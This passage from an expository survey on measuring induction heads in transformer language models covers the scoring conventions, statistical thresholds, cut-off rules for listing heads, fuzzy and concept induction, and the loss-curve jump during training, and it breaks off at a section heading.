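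In every Pythia size, accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between accuracy and token number was −0.76. With common whole words, models of 410 million parameters and up got 98.6% to 99.9% right. Niu and colleagues measured the output of the whole model, not the attention of single heads, so the drop in accuracy could arise at any step. A head might attend to the right position and still fail to raise the logit of a rare token. Their result is a good reason to expect lower prefix-matching scores on rare tokens, but they did not measure those scores.

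Restricting the choice of tokens too far causes a different problem, because tokens then repeat within the block. The Gemma tutorial uses random digits because uniformly random tokens tend to confuse the model. Its 20-digit block is 01976954310149754605, in which every digit used except 3 appears more than once. When the second copy begins with 0, a head could reasonably attend to the position after any of the three earlier zeros, but the tutorial's score counts only one of these positions.

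A head that matches single tokens perfectly and divides its attention equally among the tokens that followed each earlier occurrence of the current digit would score only 0.33 on this block. To score higher, a head must use more than one token of context to pick out the right occurrence. This problem is rare with 50 draws from a vocabulary of 50,000, because the chance that any token comes up twice is only about 2%.

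In models that process more than text, scores also depend on the type of token. Pouw and colleagues studied SpiritLM, which was made by further training Llama-2-7B on mixed sequences of text and speech, with each speech token standing for 25 milliseconds of audio. They scored its heads on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a random mixture of the two. Mostly the same heads scored highly on all three, but their scores varied with the input. Scores were generally higher in the original Llama-2-7B, and Pouw and colleagues cautiously suggest that the extra training on speech weakened induction.

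In these tests, each head's score is its total attention to matching positions divided by 150, the number of tokens in the second, third and fourth copies. This is an average over rows, which the high published scores require.

### The "mul" and "abs" options

The scale of the score can depend on the software, even when the test is the same. The `transformer_lens.head_detector` module in TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, compares a head's attention pattern with a target pattern. For induction, the target is a table of ones and zeros like the one Ji-An and colleagues build. The user supplies the text, so the same function can score a head on repeated random tokens or on a news article.

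The default option, "mul", uses the formula that Ji-An and colleagues give, and it has the same maximum score. With a start token and two copies of 50 tokens, only 50 of the 101 rows have a target, so a perfect induction head scores 50/101, or about 0.5.

The "abs" option takes the absolute difference between the two patterns and subtracts the result from 1. The documentation describes the value before subtraction as a mean difference between 0 and 2, which fits summing the differences within each row and then averaging over rows. In a row without a target, the difference is always 1, because the weights sum to 1 and the target pattern is all zeros. In a row with a target, a head that puts weight s on it has a difference of 2(1−s). Averaged over the whole sequence, a head with a standard score of s gets an "abs" score of (100s − 50)/101.

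| Standard score | "mul" | "abs" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

Both "mul" and "abs" rank heads in the same order as the standard score here. They differ when a researcher predicts how a head will divide its attention. If the prediction is 0.2 on one token and 0.8 on another, "abs" gives a higher score to a head that comes close to that split, while "mul" gives the same score to any split between the two. The developers suggest "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work.

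TransformerLens can also leave out attention to the start token. Under "mul", if this option also removes that attention from the divisor, a perfect head would score 1 again, but weak heads would score too high. A head that put 0.1 attention on each target and the rest on the start token would score 1, although its standard score is 0.1.

Yin and Steinhardt also do not fully specify the scale. They compute their scores with TransformerLens on 1,000 random sequences and divide by "total attention mass" to get a value between 0 and 1. If that mass includes the first copy, the maximum score is about 0.5. They select heads by rank, so this does not affect which heads they pick.

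### A simulated null for short contexts

When the test sequence is very short, a high score can be due to chance. Aoyama and colleagues saw this when they trained small models with context sizes (the longest input a model accepts) from 4 to 2,048 tokens. To fit the test into the context, they made the block half the context size, up to 50 tokens. With contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, the scores were fairly high but stayed roughly flat throughout training.

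To find out what a random head would score without induction, they simulated attention weights from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the available positions is equally likely. They used the resulting scores, called the simulated null, to find the score a random head would exceed only 1% of the time.

| Context size | Block length | Even-attention score | Score needed at the 1% level |
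|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The even-attention column here assumes no start token, because two copies of the block already fill the context. None of the three context sizes produced scores above its threshold, and Aoyama and colleagues concluded that induction heads do not form in such short contexts.

The thresholds are much higher than the even-attention scores because a random head does not attend evenly. In any one row it may put most of its weight on the target by chance, and when only two rows are averaged, one such row can raise the score a lot. Averaging an independent Dirichlet draw for each row of the second copy gives thresholds of about 0.68, 0.34 and 0.16, close to the published values. The same calculation for a block of 50 gives roughly 0.02, barely above the even-attention score of 0.014. At that length, a head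 with almost any systematic preference for the target will pass the test, so passing shows very little.

The null also assumes that a head's behavior in one row is unrelated to its behavior in the next, whereas trained heads follow the same rule in every row. In the shortest context, the block has two tokens, so a sequence might be "violet anchor violet anchor". At the second "violet", the target is the first "anchor", which is also the token immediately before. A previous-token head would therefore score 1 and clear the threshold of 0.72. Aoyama and colleagues reported no induction heads at this size, so the weakness produced no false positives, but a positive result would not have been evidence of induction.

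A better control would keep the same head, replace the second copy with fresh random tokens, and measure how much weight the head still puts on the same positions. Any remaining weight does not depend on the repetition. Pouw and colleagues use a related control when they score heads on real prompts. They record a head's attention to a randomly chosen earlier token as well as its attention to the token after the earlier occurrence.

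### The best of many heads

Aoyama and colleagues plot the best score among all the heads in a model, but their thresholds match the calculation for a single random head. Their smallest models have 2 layers of 8 heads. If each of 16 random heads has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. At the same rate, the chance is about 76% for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and one would expect about ten of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B to pass by luck.

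The usual remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of heads, so with 16 heads each one has to pass at the 0.0625% level. With a context of 4 tokens, the calculation above gives a threshold of 0.68 for a single head and 0.82 after the correction. Heads in the same model are not independent, so the percentages in the last paragraph are approximate, but the correction is valid with or without independence. It also does not change the conclusion about short contexts, because a best head that scores below the looser threshold is also below the stricter one.

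With blocks of about 50 tokens, the correction is irrelevant for a head that scores 0.9, but it matters for weak heads, very short contexts and early training, when it can be unclear whether a small rise in the best score means anything. Picking the best head also biases its score upward, because the choice favors heads that happened to do well on the test sequences. Scoring the chosen head again on fresh sequences removes this bias. The bias should be small for strong heads, since the 95% confidence intervals that Saldaña Ulloa gives for the best heads of eight small models are at most 0.007 wide.

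### Where real heads score

Those eight best heads all come close to the maximum:

| Model | Heads | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 0.869 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 72 | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.935 |
| OPT-125M | 144 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 0.978 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.964 |
| OPT-350M | 384 | 0.949 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.971 |

The model with the fewest heads has the lowest best score, as expected from taking the maximum of a smaller set, but eight models are too few to separate this effect from differences in size and training. The best score is therefore a poor way to tell models apart. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, has a best score of 0.98, the same as Pythia-160M after rounding.

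In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads, or roughly 31, score 0.3 or more, and Crosbie and Shutova note that these heads are spread across the layers. GPT-2 small has a clearer break. In one run with two copies of 32 tokens, averaged over ten sequences, five heads in layers 5 to 7 scored between 0.81 and 0.93. The sixth scored 0.55, and the next four ranged from 0.50 down to 0.44. The gap of 0.26 between the fifth and sixth heads makes it natural to count five induction heads in this model, but it would be misleading to call the next five non-induction heads, because they still put around half of their attention on the target, more than twenty times as much as chance.

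### Ways to draw the line

Researchers who want a list of induction heads have to cut this distribution somewhere, and they do it in several ways.

Some sources use a fixed score as a threshold. Crosbie and Shutova mention 0.3 as a sign that a head has some specialization in prefix matching, although they do not select heads by it. The Gemma tutorial prints heads in descending order of score and stops soon after the score drops below 0.1. On inspection, only the first four or five attend crisply to the target, and the tutorial then disables the top five.

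Other studies select a top percentage of the ranked heads, such as the top 1% and top 3% in Crosbie and Shutova. Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% as induction heads, following an earlier study of a different kind of head, and say they want to separate meaningful heads from the long tail of other heads. In their removal experiments, they vary the percentage from 1% to 20%.

Other papers select a fixed number of top-scoring heads. Pouw and colleagues take the top 50 for speech tokens and the top 50 for text tokens, using scores from real prompts, and find 25 heads on both lists. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share only two or three. Bajaj and colleagues remove heads in batches, starting with the highest-ranked, up to 300, which is nearly 30% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

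Some work sets no cut-off. Olsson and colleagues treat prefix matching as a matter of degree. *Induction Mosaic* shows the score of every head in about 40 open models on a heat map and leaves the judgment to the reader. HeadVis, a tool described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, plots heads as points on axes the user chooses, one of which can be an induction score, so the user can pick out the extremes by eye.

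Applied to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with the scores from the run above, these rules and a few variations on them give very different lists:

| Rule | Heads selected | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1 | 0.7% |
| Top 2% | 2 or 3, depending on rounding | 1.4% or 2.1% |
| Top 3% | 4 | 2.8% |
| Score of 0.8 or more | 5 | 3.5% |
| Score of 0.5 or more | 6 | 4.2% |
| Score of 0.4 or more | at least 10 | at least 7% |
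| Score of 0.3 or more | at least 10 | at least 7% |
| Best head in each layer | 12 | 8.3% |
| Top 50 | 50 | 35% |

Every percentage rule in the table misses at least one of the five heads above the gap, and the top 1% rule selects only one of them. Removing the top 1% of heads from this model would leave four strong induction heads in place, so researchers could easily conclude that induction heads matter little.

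Taking the best head in each layer would do worse. In GPT-2 small, two of the five strong heads are in layer 5 and two are in layer 7, so this rule would keep only three of them. The other nine heads it selected would come from layers where no head scores above 0.55. One would be in the first layer, where no earlier head exists to write the information that the two-head mechanism needs. Layer does matter when choosing control heads. Crosbie and Shutova draw their random controls from the same layers as the induction heads they remove, so that the comparison does not confuse a head's function with its depth.

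### Why a cut-off does not travel

Taking the top 3% of heads selects heads that are not comparable between GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Crosbie and Shutova use this rule to remove 31 heads from Llama-3-8B, the weakest of which score about 0.3, meaning they put less than a third of their attention on the target. In GPT-2 small, the same rule would select only heads scoring 0.86 or higher and would leave out one very strong head.

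A larger model does not always have more heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, while Pythia-1B has 128, each of them wider. Taking the top 2% selects about eight heads in Pythia-410M, two or three in Pythia-1B, and one in Pythia-70M, which has 48 heads. If removing the top 2% affects these models differently, the reason could simply be the number of heads removed.

A fixed cut-off is independent of the number of heads but tied to the protocol. On the same test sequence, a cut-off of 0.3 in the standard score corresponds to 0.15 under "mul" and −0.20 under "abs". Keeping the cut-off at 0.3 would therefore require a standard score of about 0.6 under "mul" and about 0.8 under "abs". In GPT-2 small, switching to "abs" without changing the cut-off would reduce the number of heads that pass from ten or more to five.

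Changes of scale like these don't affect the ranking of heads, because they multiply every score by the same factor. Changes to the test that affect heads differently can alter the ranking. For example, using a block of digits lowers the scores of heads that match a single token more than those of heads that match several, and using speech tokens raises some heads' scores relative to others.

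## What the score misses on natural text

A head that passes any of these cut-offs can follow an exact repeat of random tokens. Ordinary text rarely contains long exact repeats, and some of the highest-scoring heads behave quite differently on it.

### High-scoring heads that translate and classify

In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that pass both behavioral tests and also do something more abstract than copying. They describe two, along with a plain copying head for comparison:

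| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | What it does on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats earlier names, phrases and sentences |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the word in another language that should come next |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to earlier lines in the same category |

The literal copying head has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three, so a high score does not mean that a head is especially literal.

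Olsson and colleagues demonstrated the literal copying head on the opening of *Harry Potter*, with its first sentences repeated at the end. The head attends back to earlier uses of "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son", then follows the repeated sentences word by word, as one would expect from the random-token test.

The text for the translation head gives one sentence in English, then in French, then in German. While the model reads the French version, the head attends to the English translation of the next French word. At "jamais", for example, it attends to "seen", because the next French word is "vu". When plotted, the attention weights form only a rough diagonal because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word. The head's copying score may be low partly because the head should raise the logit of the attended word's translation, not of the word itself.

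In the text for the pattern-matching head, each line names a month or a color, then an animal or a fruit, and ends with a colon and a label from 0 to 3 for the combination. For example, "June lion" gets 0 and "yellow lion" gets 2. At the colons, the head puts about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, which are in earlier lines of the same category.

Literal matching on one or two tokens would do worse than that. A head that matched only the colon would match every earlier line, and about a quarter of those have the right label. A head that also matched the preceding word would favor earlier lines with "lion" before the colon, but only half of those have the right label, because the label also depends on the first word. Exact repeats of a whole line are probably too rare to make up the difference.

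Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and do not report how many high-scoring heads behave this way. Three heads from one model show that a head can score high even when its work on text is abstract, but not how often that happens.

### A score on ordinary text, and a rhyme it cannot see

One remedy is to measure induction on ordinary text, as *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) does for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. Its natural-text induction score averages a head's attention from the second [A] to the first [B] over every pair of positions in a standard dataset that fits the literal pattern [A][B] … [A]. This score differs from the prefix-matching score only in the text used, so the token at the query position must still be identical to the token before the key position.

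If the natural-text score is a plain average over pairs, it has the same low upper limit as a plain average over several copies of a random block. For a token that occurs n times, the average cannot exceed 2/n, which is 0.04 for a "the" that occurs 50 times in a document. A head with a modest natural-text score may therefore be an excellent induction head, and scores are comparable only between heads scored on the same text.

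Luger and colleagues also found heads that mainly do something other than follow the literal pattern. In a passage of verse, one of these heads attended most strongly from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so the head could not have been following a literal repeat. The two words rhyme, and the model was about to end a line.

To find out what produced this match, they broke the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. A feature here is a property of the text that researchers can read out of the model's internal activity, such as "the current token is a line break". The explanation has two parts:

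1. On the query side, at "gleam", the strongest feature stands for an "ea" sound at the end of a line. On the key side, at the earlier line break, it stands for a line break after an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token before this one was X". Here a shared sound does the work of the shared token.
2. Once the head has attended to the line break, it copies it. The strongest feature at the attended position is "the current token is a line break", and its effect on the output is to make a line break more likely. A literal induction head does the same.

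In fuzzy induction, the earlier context matches in meaning, sound or structure without matching token for token. It differs from literal induction only in the matching step. Luger and colleagues report heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

The natural-text induction score leaves out the pair formed by "gleam" and the line break after "dream" because it does not fit [A][B] … [A]. The score would be the same if the head gave that line break no attention. The score on random tokens also misses this behavior, since a random block has no line endings to rhyme. Fuzzy matching can even lower the score when a query has both a literal match and a fuzzy one, because the attention row sums to 1 and any weight on the fuzzy match is unavailable for the literal match.

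The rhyming head's score is probably not zero, since the same head also performs ordinary induction on repeats of "I'm". Luger and colleagues find that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers are more often fuzzy. They still use the score to find candidates but warn that it "does not track fuzzy induction".

Measures averaged over ordinary text can also hide strong, literal induction heads. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict each head's output from its average attention between types of token, then measure how far the real output departs from the prediction. On web text, the induction heads of GPT-2 small are among the third of heads that depart least. When the researchers gave the model each passage twice in a row, the departure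 grew most, out of all 144 heads, in four induction heads in layers 5 to 7. Adler and colleagues explain that ordinary text rarely contains the repetition these heads respond to, which is a good reason to keep the random-token test alongside measures on ordinary text.

### How much of a head's effect literal matching explains

In Adam Scherlis's test, described in the first section, replacing the attention of induction heads with an idealized pattern of literal token matches recovered about 65% of the loss difference, and adding two-token matches recovered a further 10%. The remaining quarter depends on attention that neither rule describes, so these heads do more than match tokens literally. Scherlis also noticed that their output side does some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings, even in a two-layer model without MLPs.

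Redwood researchers later applied a stricter method, causal scrubbing, to a similar two-layer model with eight heads per layer. They hypothesized which of a head's inputs matter, replaced all the others with inputs from an unrelated text, and ran the model. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

The loss was measured on web text, only after tokens where induction predicts better than token-pair frequencies do, a choice that favors induction. It was 0.160 with the model intact and 0.213 when the model's two induction heads processed unrelated text. Each hypothesis is scored by the percentage of this 0.053 gap that it closes.

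The standard two-head account closed only 35%. It makes three claims, which the researchers also tested separately. Restricting the values to the attended token's embedding recovered 90%, and restricting the keys to the previous-token head's mark recovered 79%. Restricting the queries to the embedding of the current token recovered only 51%. These heads evidently use much more than the current token to determine where they attend. The researchers then loosened the account step by step:

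| What the induction heads may use | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard two-head mechanism | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, in queries and keys | 76% |
| Also an allowance for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |
| Also an allowance for cases where the previous-token head looks elsewhere, such as after quotation marks | 89% |

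The 35% is compatible with Scherlis's 65% because the two figures come from different tests. Scherlis fixed only where the head attends, while causal scrubbing also restricts the information that reaches the queries, keys and values. A head can attend to the literal target for reasons that the two-head account omits. In both tests, a literal one-token rule misses a substantial part of the head's contribution, even though literal induction should be easiest to isolate in this kind of model.

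*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) automates the substitution test for larger models. The researchers had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone, then replaced real heads with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. They replaced the best-matched heads first, and suspect that the earliest of these mostly attend to a single uninformative token. They do not report separate results for induction heads, so the experiment does not show how literal those heads are.

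Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, gives more direct evidence from Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 1,024 heads. He recorded every head's attention on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to "sinks", positions such as the start token that receive a head's attention when no other position is useful. Only 1.7% of the rest went to the literal induction target, the token right after the previous occurrence of the current token.

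That small share doesn't show that literal induction is unimportant, because it is an average over all heads, most of which have other functions. The effect of longer repeats is more informative. Oskin compared the attention on each induction target with the head's average attention at the same distance. Pooled over all heads, a target received 1.7 times the average after a one-token match and 3.8 times after a two-token match. For one head in layer 18, the ratios were 21 and 176.

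When a block of random tokens is repeated, the matching prefix grows by one token at each step, so nearly every position tested has a long match. In ordinary prose, a repeated "the" or "said" often has different words before it. A head's prefix-matching score will therefore tend to overstate how strongly the head attends to the short repeats common in real text.

### Induction heads that use wider context

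In ordinary text, a word often has several earlier occurrences, each followed by a different word. Induction heads differ in which occurrences they attend to. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined the heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight language model. One head mostly attended to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third spread its attention over all of them. A fourth did the same but also attended to the tokens around each target. When they scrambled the word order of the third repetition, two of the four heads almost stopped attending to it.

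A two-copy test cannot reveal these differences because each token in the second copy has only one earlier occurrence. With more copies, a rule that counts only the most recent earlier occurrence would give a lower score to the head that attends more to the first repetition.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, designed a task in which matching the current token is not enough. They put eight random tokens in four different orders, then built a shuffled sequence with eight repetitions of each ordering. In a smaller example with three tokens, the orderings might be "violet anchor seven", "anchor seven violet" and "seven anchor violet". After "seven", the next token is "violet" in the second ordering and "anchor" in the third, so a head has to use the tokens before "seven" to find the right place. A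 harder version also arranged the orderings into repeating groups.

In three Qwen2.5 models, the induction heads found with the usual test on repeated random tokens were of two kinds. "Adaptive" heads, in later layers, came to attend to successors from the correct ordering as the sequence went on. "Static" heads, in earlier layers, attended to successors regardless of the ordering.

Neither score can distinguish static heads from adaptive ones. In a repeated random block, each token has only one successor, so both kinds of head have the same target. In natural text, suppose "seven" has appeared twice with different successors, and only one of them is correct this time. A static head puts 0.45 on each successor, while an adaptive head puts 0.9 on the correct one and 0 on the other. Both heads put a total of 0.9 on the successors and average 0.45 over the two pairs. The natural-text induction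 score could separate them only if it counted just the pairs where [B] comes next, and the published definition doesn't specify whether it counts only those.

Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero to test whether these heads matter for the task. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm. The experiment removed adaptive and static heads together, so it does not show how much each kind contributes. It also used synthetic sequences rather than prose.

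The attention of adaptive and static heads was also checked on English sentences. One sentence links San Antonio to the Alamo and San Francisco to the Golden Gate Bridge, then has the writer see the Alamo and say how much he liked "San", where the text stops. An adaptive head in layer 19 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in layer 2 attended to both about equally. The same difference appeared across 32 prompts, made from 16 sentences with the two options in both orders.

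An earlier head seems to provide the context. Head 4 in layer 13 of the same model attends to the immediately preceding token, so on the two-head account it writes the information that induction heads match against. When Saanum and colleagues ablated it, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to successors of the current token, presumably because other previous-token heads supplied that information, but it almost lost its preference for the right ordering. Their explanation is that a chain of previous-token heads can pass information forward from several tokens back, which a single head could not reach. They repeated some of the experiments on four models from other families and another Qwen generation, with similar results.

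Oskin found heads using still wider context in novels. He identified sixteen heads in Mistral-7B that read from earlier occurrences of the current word, and compared them with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. The heads and the rule picked the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of cases the heads were right and the rule was wrong. In nearly 80% of those, the token just before the occurrence the heads picked did not match the token just before the current word. For example, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", reading from "to tell the coach" in the previous scene.

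Copying from the occurrence these heads attend to raised agreement with the model's own predictions by about 1.6 percentage points over a simple word-count forecaster, compared with just under 1 point for the best rule based only on the text. The evidence is correlational because Oskin ablated no heads, and the cases where the heads and the rule disagree necessarily have little overlap in preceding tokens. Still, the result suggests that a passage's subject matter helps determine which repeat a head reads from.

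### Concept induction heads

Some heads copy whole words at once. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls them concept induction heads, and calls heads that copy one token at a time token induction heads. Suppose a text contains "the windowpane", with "windowpane" split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When "the" appears again, a token induction head attends to "window", the token that followed "the" the first time. A concept induction head attends to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

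The researchers found these heads by their effects in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token name, then repeated the random tokens so that the name should come next. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other tokens, which left the model nothing to copy. They inserted one head's output from the first prompt into the model's run on the second prompt and measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token. A head that carries only the next token should affect the first token of the name, so an effect on the second suggests that the head carries the whole name. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of the name and measured the effect on the next token.

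The two rankings had little overlap at the top. Feucht and colleagues then compared next-token matching, their version of the prefix-matching score, with last-token matching, which measures attention to the final token of the coming name. In Llama-2-7B, the token induction heads generally scored high on next-token matching and the concept induction heads on last-token matching. The leading concept heads scored at most 0.20 on next-token matching. Attention to the start token does not explain these low values, because the scores weight attention by the length of each value vector, which discounts that attention.

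Ablation separates concept induction heads from token induction heads. Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words and had them translate the words, give synonyms or antonyms, or copy the list exactly. In Llama-2-7B, mean-ablating the top concept induction heads damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Ablating the top token induction heads destroyed the copying of nonsense tokens but spared the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can do it. With 32 token induction heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Results were similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

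A further experiment suggests that concept induction heads carry meaning independently of language. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of the top concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model produced the first prompt's word in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning.

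The random-token test misses concept heads because a random block contains no multi-token words, so it has no word endings to attend to. The natural-text induction score counts attention to the next word's first token ("window") but not to its last ("ane"), so it would credit a concept head only when the next word is a single token.

### Is induction a fallback?

Some heads that translate or classify also follow random repeats well. Alexandre Variengien, in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, suggests that the test itself produces this behavior. He suspects that some heads process context in complicated ways, using all the structure of ordinary text. Random tokens remove every meaningful correlation except the repetition, so these heads would fall back on induction. If so, a high score describes what a head does when it has no better cue.

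His main example comes from the GPT-2 small circuit he studied with Wang and colleagues, which completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The circuit's name mover heads attend to "Mary" and write the answer. Two of them are in the top 10% of heads for both prefix matching and copying, so the behavioral definition makes them induction heads. But in this sentence, they pick the name that has not been repeated. The two heads that the study does label induction heads also work differently here. Their output reaches the name movers through other heads and helps the model avoid the repeated name "John".

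Wang and colleagues also report that most of the name movers, including backups that take over when the main ones fail, write toward the next token on repeated random tokens. The related heads that lower the logit of the correct name write against the next token.

If the fallback argument held strictly, a head would follow literal repeats only when other cues were absent. The rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does not fit, because it matched literal repeats and rhymes in the same passage of ordinary verse. Olsson and colleagues' explanation fits this head better. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general matching rule, as translating English into English is the same as copying it. On this view, the head always attends to the closest match, and an identical token is the closest possible match.

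If literal copying is a special case of what the translation head does, the head performs one computation throughout, and its high score on random tokens is evidence of how it works on text. The score may tell us very little about that if induction is a fallback. The special-case account seems right for the translation and rhyming heads, whose behavior on text is a looser version of [A][B] … [A]. It is less convincing for name movers, since picking out a name that occurred once isn't a looser form of repeating what followed an earlier match.

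Not every head that uses context falls back on induction. The leading concept induction heads, for example, do not have high next-token scores on random tokens. Variengien himself reports other exceptions in a comment below his essay. He and others measured a head's sensitivity to context by replacing distant text in the head's input with text from another document and recording how much the model's loss rose. Some heads in GPT-2 small were sensitive by this measure but had low induction scores.

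That report gives no scores or names of heads, and Variengien says it is unclear whether these heads do some form of induction on ordinary text or something else. He had no confident answer when a reader asked whether some heads might perform induction on text but stay inactive on random tokens, which are very unlike the training data.

A more direct test would keep an exact repeat in place, restore other cues such as grammar or a shared topic one at a time, and record when a high-scoring head's attention leaves the literal target. None of these studies ran this test. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that some high-scoring heads do other things on natural text, and that some heads that depend heavily on context never score high, rather than a general fallback.

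### Heads with too narrow a label, and heads the test does not find

A researcher who calls a translation head a copying head because of its high score has found the right head but described it too narrowly. The score is accurate, since the head does copy repeated random tokens, but it doesn't show that the head only copies.

The same thing happens with labels unrelated to induction. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line. On ordinary text, it also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 to each other, and does the same with the pieces of long words. Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it identifies which earlier content is about to come up again, with multiple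 choice as one instance.

A narrow label is fairly easy to correct because researchers already know which head to examine. They can look at the passages where it attends most strongly to see what else it does, although Luger and colleagues found this much harder for heads in middle layers than in early layers.

Heads with low scores are left off the list, so the score gives researchers no reason to examine them. Concept induction heads are the clearest case. Saanum and colleagues also found heads outside their induction list that learned to attend to the correct ordering. Oskin's method picked out thirteen heads in both halves of his novels, and four of them attend more to the earlier copy of the current word than to the word after it. A standard prefix-matching score counts only attention to the word after that copy and would probably rank these four heads low, though Oskin did not run the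 random-token test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gives a different kind of example. It identifies ten "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none of which is among the seven heads that pass the paper's tests for both prefix matching and copying.

Lowering the cut-off would not solve this. It would add a concept head with a next-token score of 0.1, but also many heads that put a little weight on the target for unrelated reasons, and it would still miss a head that scores near zero. Finding such heads requires a test designed for what they do, such as last-token matching for concept heads, so the researcher must first guess the behavior. Variengien's context-replacement measure doesn't require a guess, but it shows only that a head depends on distant text, not what the head takes from that text.

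The two errors also distort experiments in opposite directions. If a list of "literal copying" heads includes a translation head, removing the listed heads will also damage translation, and the researcher may overestimate the role of literal copying. If the list omits fuzzy and concept heads, those heads stay in place, and the damage will understate what induction in the broad sense contributes.

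## The score and the loss curve during training

Testing a finished model shows which heads match prefixes, but not when they learned to do it or what else changed at the time. To find out, researchers run the same tests on copies of the model's weights saved during training, called snapshots or checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues did this with 34 models in 2022 and found that heads with high prefix-matching scores appear early, over a short stretch of training. The loss-difference score (the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th) rises in the same stretch.

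### How the 2022 study tracked its models

Olsson and colleagues trained each model once. The small models have one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens over 10,000 steps. Each has 200 snapshots, one every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. The six larger models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Each has only 14 or 15 snapshots, taken at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling each time.

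Every snapshot was run on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, and the loss was recorded at every position. Averaging over the texts gives a curve of loss against position, and the loss-difference score comes from two points on that curve. The repeated-random-token test was also run on each snapshot, so every head has a prefix-matching score for each saved moment of training.

### The jump

In models with at least two layers, the loss-difference score starts below 0.15 nats, rises to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stays there. A drop in loss of x nats multiplies the probability the model gives to the actual next token by eˣ, taking the geometric mean over tokens. So early in training, a model gives the actual next token at most 16% more probability at the 500th position than at the 50th. After the jump, it gives about 50% more.

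Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final score forms in this window. If the final score is 0.4, the score must start at 0.1 or less, since a rise from 0.15 would account for only a little over 60%.

The prefix-matching scores of some heads also jump in the window. The loss curve has a bump there. Loss normally falls more and more slowly as training goes on, but here it falls faster again for a while, which happens nowhere else in the run. The overall pattern of the model's predictions changes too. To track this, Olsson and colleagues recorded each snapshot's loss on one token from each of the 10,000 texts. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists of 10,000 losses vary most, to plot each snapshot as a point on a plane. Each model traces a path on this plane as it trains, and the path turns sharply in the window.

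One-layer models show none of this. They form no induction heads, their loss-difference score never rises much, and their loss curve has no bump.

Before the window, the loss largely stops falling past about the 50th position in a text, but after the window it keeps falling well beyond that point. The choice of the 50th and 500th positions therefore does not create the jump.

Olsson and colleagues located the window from the slope of the loss-difference score, so the window necessarily lines up with that score. The real finding is that the rise in the head scores, the bump in the loss curve and the turn in the training path also fall inside it. The change is more abrupt in the large models, where the window covers 1% to 2% of training, than in the small ones, where it covers a quarter.

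### Two names in Harry Potter

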